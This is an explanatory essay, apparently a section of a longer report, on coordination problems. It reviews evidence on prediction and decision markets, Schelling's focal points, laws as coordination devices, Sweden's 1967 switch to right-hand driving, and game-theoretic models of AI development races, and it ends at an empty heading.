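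In the prisoner's dilemma version, even expecting the others to move would not be enough, because an author does better by staying even when certain that the others will move. Traders who understood this would expect everyone to stay, so a contract that pays out if the authors move would sell for almost nothing. The price would be accurate, but the authors would stay until someone changed the payoffs.

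## Results from prediction and decision markets

Public prediction markets have usually forecast about as well as the best alternative, and sometimes better. The evidence on decision markets is much more limited, consisting mainly of several dozen choices by cryptocurrency groups and one small trial against a human committee.

### A million forecasts and a few elections

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts on about a million settled questions from two real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, and two platforms that don't use real money, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, so events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, but forecasts in some important areas were consistently too high or too low. Tabarrok (2026) praised the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

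But calibration is a weak test. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that a market giving every team a 50% chance in every match would be perfectly calibrated while providing no information about which team will win. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

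*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used this score to compare markets with poll-based models in the 2024 US elections, partly with data that Kalshi supplied. In the presidential race, four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three leading models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. The markets' scores correspond to giving Donald Trump a chance of about 57% to 59%, and the models' scores to about 50%. This is weaker evidence for the markets than it looks, because Trump won and anyone who leaned further his way would have beaten the models. Kalshi also did better than the models in all seven battleground states, but results in those states tend to move together.

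The models forecast races for the House of Representatives more accurately than the markets did. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election. Its prices scored 0.241, hardly better than guessing, while the model from FiveThirtyEight, a polling analysis site, scored 0.192 (lower is better). Traders put less than $250,000 into these contracts, or about $10,000 per district. A learned society's market on its own journal would probably attract even less money.

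Rankings of the markets depend on the measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle, in which prices favoured the correct outcome 93% of the time on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, had the worst score of the five markets in Crane and Strumpf's presidential comparison. A site can get a higher percentage of correct favourites by listing easier races, so this measure can't show that small markets forecast better.

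Prediction markets did less well in 2026. On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong a roughly 95% chance of winning, but David Crowley won (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). One miss proves little, since a perfectly calibrated market should be wrong about one in twenty of its 95% favourites. A New York Times analysis of the November midterms, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), is more informative. It found that for most of the race the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators, and that they did better only near election day, when the polls were out of date.

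A National Bureau of Economic Research paper found Kalshi's economic forecasts "comparable" to the Bloomberg consensus of economists, according to The Capital Spectator's *New Research Highlights Value Of Forecasts From Betting Markets*. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which analysed 353 million trades, found that prices in political markets tend to sit too close to 50%, so political events priced at 70 cents tend to happen more than 70% of the time. A scholar waiting for a market to show a 60% chance that colleagues will move would need to know whether prices in that kind of market have a similar bias.

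Most of the money in prediction markets goes to questions whose answers wouldn't help anyone make a decision. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), whose author runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting. Of some 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, the author judged 6,797 potentially useful. Heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Some thinly traded markets were badly wrong. In December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant struck, Kalshi's price implied a 3% chance that German COVID cases would exceed a level they then exceeded.

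### Insiders and suspected manipulators

An outsider often can't tell whether a trader is trying to manipulate a market or is just confident in the bet. In autumn 2024, when Polymarket's price for a Trump win was well above the models' forecasts, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was manipulating it. Crane and Strumpf note that Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once it was known who had placed the bets and why.

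Insider trading may also make prices less informative most of the time, because traders who expect to lose to insiders may stop betting. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. If the bettors had inside information, they made the price more accurate, but only a few hours before the announcement.

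Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) report in *Corporate Prediction Markets* that in earlier cases of apparent manipulation in public markets, other traders bet against the manipulator and reduced the effect. This correction requires enough attentive traders, which the thinner markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment may have lacked.

### Accurate markets that companies dropped

Companies run markets for small groups of employees, often with little at stake. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries. At Ford, the market's weekly sales forecasts had a mean squared error 25% lower than the company expert's. The comparison covered six vehicle models over a short period, and the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.104). The markets at Google and Koch also beat estimates by knowledgeable employees, though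 those employees may have put less effort into their estimates than Ford's expert.

Google paid out $10,000 in prizes each quarter, about $25 to $100 per active trader. Its traders were too optimistic about the company's projects at first, but this bias faded as more experienced traders bet against it. Ford's employees also overestimated how focus groups would receive proposed car features. Features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level of interest. Ford nevertheless said that the markets had helped it decide against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum.

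A market could change what managers did. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to fill a senior executive post, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" and announced that management had changed its plans for the role. Google filled the post that quarter.

Even so, most companies stopped after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's market predicted printer sales better than the company's own forecasts, but the company seems to have dropped it when a collaboration with academics ended, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021). Google's first market closed after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues say they are much more confident that companies fail to adopt these markets than they are in any explanation of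 why.

Several things may discourage companies from using prediction markets. Someone has to write questions that are precise enough to settle and relevant to a decision, and employees have to spend time trading. The benefits may be too small to notice, since Ford's 25% reduction in squared error is only about a 13% reduction in the size of a typical error. The markets can also embarrass people. If a manager has promised to finish a project by June and the market price implies a 20% chance, the whole company can see that colleagues don't believe it.

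Secrecy makes it hard for companies to run internal markets on the most valuable questions. Google's chief economist Hal Varian, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, gave the example of an acquisition known to only a few people. Anyone who saw a market on whether it would go through would become an insider under securities rules. Google started a second market in 2020, and more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions. But the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it.

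### MetaDAO and its token price

MetaDAO, an online organisation on the Solana blockchain, uses markets to make decisions, with the goal of raising the price of its own token. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains that each major proposal, such as building a new product, gets a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the token. The proposal passes if the average "pass" price is far enough above the "fail" price.

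Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a required gap of 3% and argues that the method seems useful only for decisions big enough to move the token price. If all of an organisation's tokens were worth $10 million, a proposal would have to add $300,000 to pass, so a sensible one that added $100,000 would fail.

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions across nine organisations since MetaDAO's launch in November 2023. One of the organisations, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, though some may have been hoping to receive free tokens. A group can therefore run itself this way, but these counts aren't evidence that it decides well, because nobody observed what the token would have been worth after the opposite decision, and no committee decided the same questions for comparison.

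Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price, and spent $250,000 trying to push the markets in the proposal's favour. Other traders bet against this and the proposal failed, according to the founder's account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. This was an easy test of whether the markets could resist manipulation, since any trader could see that selling tokens too cheaply would hurt the other holders.

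A proposer who promises useful work but doesn't intend to do it is harder to stop. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, the proposer asks for $300,000 for work that would cost $180,000. If the proposal passes and the work is never done, a token is worth $0.99. The proposer buys "pass" tokens at $1.02 to keep their price above the "fail" price of $1.00. If sceptical traders sell the proposer 4 million tokens, the proposer loses 3 cents on each, or $120,000, but still makes $180,000 overall, compared with $120,000 for doing the work.

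### Optimism's contest with a committee

The most informative trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains. Its Grants Council and a set of decision markets each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project was to get 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Success was measured by how much the dollar value of the assets each project held on those blockchains grew over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots.

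The markets and the council had two picks in common, so the comparison rests on the three projects that only one of them picked on each side. The markets' three grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The markets' picks included the two best performers overall and the worst.

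The forecasts were far too high. Traders expected the markets' five choices to gain $239 million in total, but a participant in the online discussion put the actual gain at about $31 million. Overestimating every project equally would not affect the decision, because only the ranking counts. But the markets' first choice, Rocket Pool, which the council had ranked second, was forecast to gain $59 million and gained nothing. Optimism has suggested that traders with play money had nothing to lose by exaggerating, and that some may have traded to win grants for projects they favoured.

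Another flaw was that traders forecast how much each project would grow if it received a grant, not how much the grant would add to that growth. A project that would gain $50 million without a grant and $51 million with one would rank above a project that would gain nothing without a grant and $20 million with one, although the grant would add $1 million to the first and $20 million to the second. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found an apparent effect of the grants on growth, but it lost statistical significance after adjustment for each project's earlier growth.

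A council participant objected that members had received little more than "names on a spreadsheet" and had left some votes blank. The participant suggested that choosing projects at random would have made a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Three projects on each side are too few to show which method is better. Optimism expected the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap to run a follow-up with a different question and without play money.

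### How the Pentagon's market ended

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the Policy Analysis Market to forecast political and military instability in the Middle East, but the market never opened to public trading. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* gives a designer's account. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight countries. They would also have forecast combinations of events, such as a withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia and its effect on stability there and in neighbouring states.

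The team worried more about attracting too few traders than about attracting terrorists. In an early trial, a dozen students trading real money over a few days had made only about a dozen trades. A hundred testers, each given $100, were due to start in September 2003.

On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project as a way to bet on terrorist attacks. The website's sample screen had included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, which Hanson describes as colourful examples of miscellaneous items. The senators worried that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks (MSNBC 2003). Charles Polk, whose company was developing the market, answered that such bets would have provided the kind of warning the market was designed to give.

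The project planned to limit bets to a few tens of dollars, so an attacker could have earned very little. But the limit also weakens Polk's reply, because it would give someone with secret knowledge little reason to reveal it. The defense secretary cancelled the programme the next day. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress had asked the team before then whether the accusations were true or whether it could remove the offending parts. The project was already vulnerable because the Senate had voted to end funding for the office that housed it, over privacy concerns about another programme there.

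The cancellation therefore gives no evidence about whether the market would have forecast well. It suggests that sponsors of markets on violent events need political support before they publish an example.

### Markets on AI policy

Most real-money markets on AI are bets on which company will have the best model on a given date. Asterisk counts dozens of these markets, with $25 million in trading volume. Kalshi settles its weekly contracts using a ranking based on users' votes, and Asterisk doubts that a policymaker would learn much from these contracts.

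Markets on what an AI pause or treaty would achieve appear to be very rare. FutureSearch's forecasts of AI damage with and without an American pause came from a single AI model, not from traders. Metaculus has run conditional questions on other policies. One asked how many people Britain would imprison under each main party, and forecasters expected slightly more under the Conservatives. Astral Codex Ten called this result unsurprising. Asterisk says the people who might use such forecasts haven't used them.

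It would be hard to attract traders to a real-money market on the effects of a pause, because nearly every bet would be refunded. If a pause had a 1.5% chance of happening, as in FutureSearch's example, a trader who bought a contract priced 10 cents too low would gain an average of only 0.15 cents.

### Why catastrophe is hard to price

A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out can't give a useful price. No buyer could ever collect, so the contract is worthless as an investment whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%, and sellers would never have to pay out, whatever price they sold it for.

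Smaller disasters leave survivors who can collect, but the contract prices are hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI disaster kills more than a million people by 2040, and a contract pays $1 if that happens. If the exchange would collapse in half of those cases, the contract is worth only 5 cents. If the exchange would always pay, and survivors would need money twice as much as people do in normal times, traders might pay about 18 cents. Both figures ignore the interest traders would give up by waiting. An official who sees a price of 12 cents can't tell whether traders think the risk is high and doubt they will be paid, or think it is low and want insurance.

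Somebody also has to decide whether the predicted event has happened. The Policy Analysis Market originally had a worldwide scope, but its designers cut it to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged so much to judge how unstable each country had been. People could argue for years about whether AI caused a disaster. If criminals used an AI model to write part of the code that shut down a power grid and people died, one judge might blame AI and another the criminals or the grid's operator.

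Settling a contract on an official announcement avoids that argument but changes what traders are forecasting. Scientific American reports that after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year at 19%, and later at 5%. They were forecasting what the organisation would announce as well as how the disease would spread.

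A sponsor could instead ask about smaller and earlier harms, such as whether AI will cause more than $1 billion of damage next year. Traders could expect to be paid soon, and the sponsor could check the forecasts against many outcomes. But a pause might prevent a rare catastrophe without changing the number of ordinary accidents. If so, a market on accidents would show no benefit from the pause.

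## How laws, dates and standards coordinate expectations

People can sometimes coordinate without the organiser that pledge drives and markets need, because each can guess what the others will do. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) called the option they settle on a focal point. A law, a date or a technical standard can create a focal point.

### Meeting in New York

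Schelling asked people to imagine that they and another person had each been told to meet the other in New York City, with no agreed place and no way to communicate. In an informal sample from around New Haven, Connecticut, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When they were also asked to pick a time, nearly all chose noon.

Other puzzles in the set had the same form, in that any answer was right if the other person gave it too:

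| Task | Most popular answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Name any sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

Two people ticking squares at random would match about 6% of the time. With the answers Schelling collected, at least a third of pairs would match.

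Different answers stand out to different people. Schelling later told the Richmond Fed that many of the original respondents were students when most New England colleges were single-sex. Couples often met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central.

People also coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people a map and asked where they would go to find another parachutist with the same map. When the map showed one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would all have met. The four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

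### When people want different things

Later experiments measured how much of this success comes from deliberate reasoning. In Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's *The Nature of Salience* (1994), 88 people named any flower they liked, while another 90 earned more if their answer matched an anonymous partner's. Richard McAdams reports in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that 35% of the first group and 67% of the second said "rose". Some people in the second group evidently switched to "rose" from another flower because they realised it was the most likely answer. The group trying to match did significantly better on 19 of 20 such questions.

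These players had no reason to prefer one meeting point to another. Schelling also tried heads or tails with unequal prizes. If both players said heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and if both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Most players still chose heads, with 16 of 22 doing so in one role and 15 of 22 in the other. But random pairs of these players would match only 58% of the time, compared with about 75% in the version without a conflict. Choosing at random would produce a match 50% of the time.

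Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even tiny differences in payoff could disrupt coordination on a focal point. One of their games asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student. Each player chose between two Chicago skyscrapers, and they would win money only if they chose the same one. When the prizes were equal, most players chose the better-known building and pairs coordinated often. Pairs coordinated much less reliably when one player would get $110 and the other $100, with the building determining who got more. In some of the two-option games, a 2% difference in payoff pushed coordination below the rate expected from random choices.

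Players can do worse than chance if each leans towards the building that pays them more. If each chooses that building 70% of the time, they will meet only 42% of the time. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people look at the money first and use a label, such as a building's fame, only to break a tie. This is probably too strong, since labels still have some influence in games with three options. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal but not when they were unequal.

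A public message can coordinate people better than a label can. McAdams reviews an experiment in which players chose among three options and had no conflict of interest. A suggestion from the experimenters raised coordination from 40% to 98%. The same team then offered pairs a choice between splits of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When the experimenters recommended the same unequal split in all six rounds, more than half of the players ignored them and stayed with 5 and 5. When the recommendation alternated, so that each side would get the 7 three times, all the players eventually followed it. An organiser who has to ask some people to accept less may therefore do better by rotating who gets the smaller share.

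### How a law can work without punishment

McAdams uses these results to argue that a law can change behaviour by changing what people expect of one another, even if nobody enforces it. Suppose a country has no custom about which side of the road to use. The government announces that everyone should drive on the left, but drivers know it will not punish anyone who doesn't. Each driver now has a reason to expect others to drive on the left, and does the same to avoid a collision.

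Shared expectations can also coordinate people whose interests conflict. Suppose two drivers reach a junction and each wants to go first. A driver gets 2 for going while the other waits, 0 for waiting while the other goes, 1 if both wait and −2 if they collide. If *p* is the chance that the other driver waits, going is worth 4*p* − 2 on average and waiting is worth *p*, so a driver should go only if *p* is above two thirds. A bystander who waves one driver forward and signals the other to stop raises *p* for the first and lowers it for the second. If this puts *p* above two thirds for the first driver and below it for the second, both do best to follow the signals, even if they think the bystander's choice is unfair and face no penalty for ignoring it.

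McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, ran a laboratory game of this type. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when participants knew that a mechanical process had picked the message at random. A message from another participant had a stronger effect than a random one only if that participant had been chosen on merit to send it.

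A newspaper or a religious leader could also announce which side of the road to drive on. McAdams argues that laws have an advantage because they are usually better publicised and because a government often gives one consistent message, while private groups recommend different things. People also pay attention to laws because many carry penalties, so an unenforced law may get some of its influence from the enforced ones. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) acknowledges that this influence is hard to measure outside the laboratory. Someone may obey a one-way sign to avoid oncoming cars, to avoid a fine, or because disobeying would feel wrong.

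In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu applies the idea to punishment itself by treating police officers, judges and politicians as players too. The traditional economic account treats a law as a change in payoffs. For example, a fine leads the owner of an illegal coal mine to abandon it if the expected costs exceed the revenue. But the written law doesn't collect the fine, so someone has to decide to do it.

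Suppose collecting a fine takes an officer effort worth 1, and an officer caught neglecting this duty by a superior loses 3. The officer will collect fines only if the chance of being caught is above one third. The superior faces a similar choice about whether to check. If they all expect enforcement, each has a reason to do their part, but if none of them expects it, the law is ignored. Passing a law may shift officials from expecting no enforcement to expecting it, but it can't sustain an outcome they have no reason to uphold. Basu's examples include India's public distribution system for subsidised food, which lost 54% of its grain to diversion in 2004–05 and still lost 44% three years later.

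### When an announcement is not enough

An announcement is most likely to be enough when people mainly want to match one another and have no settled custom. McAdams describes several cases that need enforcement as well as an announcement, including the prisoner's dilemma and situations where some individuals gain from breaking a rule that suits nearly everyone else. For example, a driver might briefly cross to the wrong side of the road for a parking space, putting other people at risk.

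Even people who all want to coordinate may need enforcement if a single failure would be catastrophic. Pilots all benefit from announcing their flight paths, but if the rule were voluntary, each might worry about the one pilot who ignored it. They might take expensive precautions or stop flying. Penalties would make it easier for each pilot to trust that the others will comply.

An existing custom is another obstacle, because it is already a focal point. McAdams doubts an unenforced proclamation would make a country switch from driving on the right to driving on the left. In his example, two oncoming drivers get 0 if they choose compatible sides and −20 if they don't, so a driver should switch only if at least half of the oncoming drivers are likely to switch. All of a driver's experience on the road so far suggests they won't.

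### Sweden changes sides

Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 82.9% voted to stay on the left and 15.5% to change, according to The Generalist Academy's *Switching Sides* (2020). Only about half of those eligible voted.

Parliament approved the change anyway in May 1963. By then the number of cars had tripled from 500,000 to 1.5 million, and forecasters expected 2.8 million by 1975, so waiting would have made the switch harder. Before the switch, workers put an extra set of signals at every intersection and wrapped them in black plastic, as Rare Historical Photos describes. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* adds that operators bought over 1,000 new buses with doors on the right and put doors on both sides of 8,000 older ones. Some cities also replaced trams with buses.

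Sweden switched to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Officials kept private cars off the roads overnight while crews uncovered the new signals. For the fiftieth anniversary, owners of old cars and buses gathered in central Stockholm and changed sides again at the same hour, according to the FIA's *Motormännens Riksförbund (M) celebrates 50 years of driving on the right*.

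The switch had to happen at a fixed hour because, in a gradual change, the first driver to switch sides would have met everyone else head-on. Once half the drivers had switched, two oncoming drivers would still have chosen conflicting sides half the time. Closing the roads let the country skip these stages. Once traffic resumed on the right, even a driver who had voted against the change had a strong reason to comply.

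Sweden recorded 1,077 road deaths in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965, according to Popular Science. That is a fall of 18%, but the 1967 total includes eight months of driving on the left, and other traffic rules took effect alongside the switch. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% at first, probably because people drove more carefully, but the Adam Smith Institute says that accidents returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. Total deaths later rose again, although deaths per car kept falling as the number of cars grew. These figures show that the switch didn't cause the surge in deaths one might have feared, but they are poor evidence that driving on the right made Sweden safer.

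Sweden is also an awkward example of escape from an inadequate equilibrium, because most voters in the referendum didn't want to leave it. Popular Science reports that 57% of Swedes viewed the change favourably afterwards. The government moved the whole country from one stable convention to another without first persuading a majority, though it spent four years preparing.

### A common phone charger

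Technical standards pose a similar problem, because a charger is more useful when it fits other people's phones. In 2009 the European Commission persuaded the main phone manufacturers to sign a voluntary agreement on a common charger, based on the micro-USB connector. Most adopted it, but the agreement also allowed adapters, and Apple kept its own connector, which earned it licensing fees from accessory makers.

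The EU then passed a law in 2022 requiring the newer USB-C connector on phones sold from the end of 2024. Apple switched its iPhones to USB-C in 2023. The voluntary standard had been enough for companies that mostly wanted to match one another, but it took a legal requirement to move a company that profited from being different. Apple objected that a compulsory connector would discourage innovation. The law can be amended when a better connector appears, but until it is amended, a manufacturer can't switch to the new connector and hope that others will follow.

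### Limits that are easy to recognise

Schelling was especially interested in how enemies limit a war when they can't negotiate. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefield in Europe during the Second World War. They could have settled on a partial limit, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer to one side or the other. But "no gas" left much less to guess. Under a partial limit, each side would have had to guess which version its enemy had in mind, and then argue over whether a particular attack broke it.

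A limit of "a little" is also weak because there is always a slightly larger amount to move to. Schelling's test for a stopping point is the question "If not here, where?" A negotiator who has been demanding 60% can plausibly stop at 50%, but one who drops to 49% will look ready to concede more. An army that retreats to a river can make a stand there, but it has no obvious place to stop if it retreats a mile beyond.

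Numbers can pass this test if they are round enough. When Schelling asked people to name a sum of money, 38 of the 41 answers were powers of ten. But a round number is still one point on a scale, so someone who wants to exceed it can argue for the next one. Numerical limits on AI have the same problem.

A good limit also has to be visible, so that each side can tell whether the other has kept to it. Troops attacked with gas know that the enemy has broken a rule against using it. A rule about the size of a bomb would be harder to check, and in the Korean War the combatants observed a distinction between nuclear and other weapons rather than a limit on size.

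Finally, the limit should be hard to reinterpret. Schelling thought that the United States could weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons by using nuclear explosives to move earth in construction, because people would get used to treating them as ordinary tools. He thought that even discussing a ban on nuclear tests would strengthen the distinction. He also warned that the first use of a nuclear weapon in a limited war might destroy it for later wars, because nobody could rely on it again.

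A simple rule doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. The Geneva Protocol outlawed gas in 1925, giving both sides a clear rule they could keep if they chose to. But a later passage by Schelling, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, explains that only the threat of retaliation in kind enforced the restraint.

### Settling on a poor option

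People can converge on a focal point that suits none of them. If two of Schelling's parachutists land near each other but far from the only house on the map, both will walk to the house, a trip they would have avoided if they could have talked. In another version, only one player knew where the other had landed. Nearly all the informed players walked the whole way, while most of the uninformed ones stayed where they were. The informed players did worse because the other player's location was the only meeting point both could identify.

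A learned society that names a new journal and a starting date runs the same risk. If the announcement works, it will be because scholars expect their colleagues to follow it, and they may follow it even if the chosen journal is badly run. The old journals are also focal points, because colleagues have published in them for decades. A society that chooses badly would have to overcome the same kind of loyalty again to move everyone to another journal.

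## What kind of game AI competition is

Setting a date or a limit can be enough to change a group's behavior if each member will comply when they expect the others to. AI developers may be in this situation, called an assurance game, in which case pledges or shared limits could work with little enforcement. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, those measures would also need penalties. They may also be in neither game, for example if they would all rather race than all hold back.

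### One prize and a shared disaster

Suppose two companies are competing to develop a powerful AI system, and each can race or go slowly. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets nothing. If only one company races, it always wins. If both race or both go slowly, they have equal chances. If either company races, there is a probability *d* of a disaster, in which the prize is destroyed and each company loses 40. If both go slowly, there is no disaster, so each expects 5.

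| One company's payoff | Formula | If *d* is 5% | If *d* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 10 − 50*d* | 7.5 | 0 |
| It goes slowly alone | −40*d* | −2 | −8 |
| Both race | 5 − 45*d* | 2.75 | −4 |

If the rival races, racing is always better, by 5 − 5*d*, because the company faces the disaster either way and racing at least gives it a chance at the prize. If the rival goes slowly, racing is better only if 10 − 50*d* is more than 5, so *d* must be below 10%. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is below 10% and in an assurance game when it is higher.

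Even in the assurance game, a company goes slowly only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The required confidence is (1 − *d*)/9*d*, which is 81% when *d* is 12% and 44% when *d* is 20%. So when *d* is just above 10%, two companies that would both prefer to slow down may easily keep racing.

At 5%, a penalty for racing can help, though reassurance can't. If its rival goes slowly, a company gains 2.5 more by racing than by going slowly too, so a penalty of 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty of 5 would make going slowly better whatever the rival did.

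### When the companies disagree about the risk

Suppose company A puts *d* at 20% and company B puts it at 5%. B does better to race whatever A does. A can see this, so it races too, because it expects −4 if both race and −8 if only B does. A's promises won't change B's choice, but B prefers both going slowly (5) to both racing (2.75), so it might accept an agreement with a penalty of 3. New evidence that raised B's estimate above 10% would also help.

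Doubt about the other company's estimate can be enough to cause a race. Suppose both companies put *d* at 12%, but each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other puts it below 10%. Each can then be at most 80% sure that its rival will go slowly, but needs to be 81% sure to go slowly itself.

### What the 10% depends on

The dividing line depends on how bad a company considers a disaster. If it counts a disaster as a loss of *C* on top of the lost prize, the line is at a risk of 5/(10 + *C*). A company that cared only about losing the prize would have a *C* of zero, and would race against a slow rival at any risk below 50%. A company whose leaders put *C* at 490 would do so only below 1%. Two companies that agree on the risk can therefore be playing different games if their values of *C* differ.

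The risk threshold also changes if a company cares who wins. If losing to the rival is worth -10, an even chance of winning is worth 0 instead of 5, and racing against a slow rival is the better choice up to a risk of 20%.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer creates a 20% risk and two create more than 29%, a company does better by going slowly even when its rival races, so there is no coordination problem. Finally, the example assumes that the companies choose only once and can't react to each other. Several of the models below change this assumption.

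### The number of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI competition as a race in which each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

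If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five fully informed teams, halving the enmity between them lowers the risk from 67% to 45%. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

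*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the research limit that was best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. One lab that adopts the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly slow down. Adding labs makes each of them more willing to trade safety for speed.

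Gan also asks how much of the extra risk comes from competing for the prize and how much from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. Removing the competition first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65%. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't estimates of real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed.

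### What rivals know about each other

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. But the teams in the model choose only once. If companies can watch each other and respond, information can support restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The firms can either race or pace. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, and in this model the firms slow to the speed of safety research.

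Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. If disasters arrive at a constant rate *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety, the results are:

| Disaster rate | Stable outcomes | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
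| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

In the model, firms can sustain pacing at every level of risk where both prefer it. Below the lower cutoff, both earn more if both race. Above it, a firm that speeds up gains little, because its rival sees this at once and speeds up too. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, each is again tempted to speed up, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the middle range of risk, they then keep pacing only if the delay before a rival notices is short enough.

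In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop for good but can't slow down. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. But faster news doesn't always help. When firms trust each other only moderately, it can lead each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

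### The size of the lead

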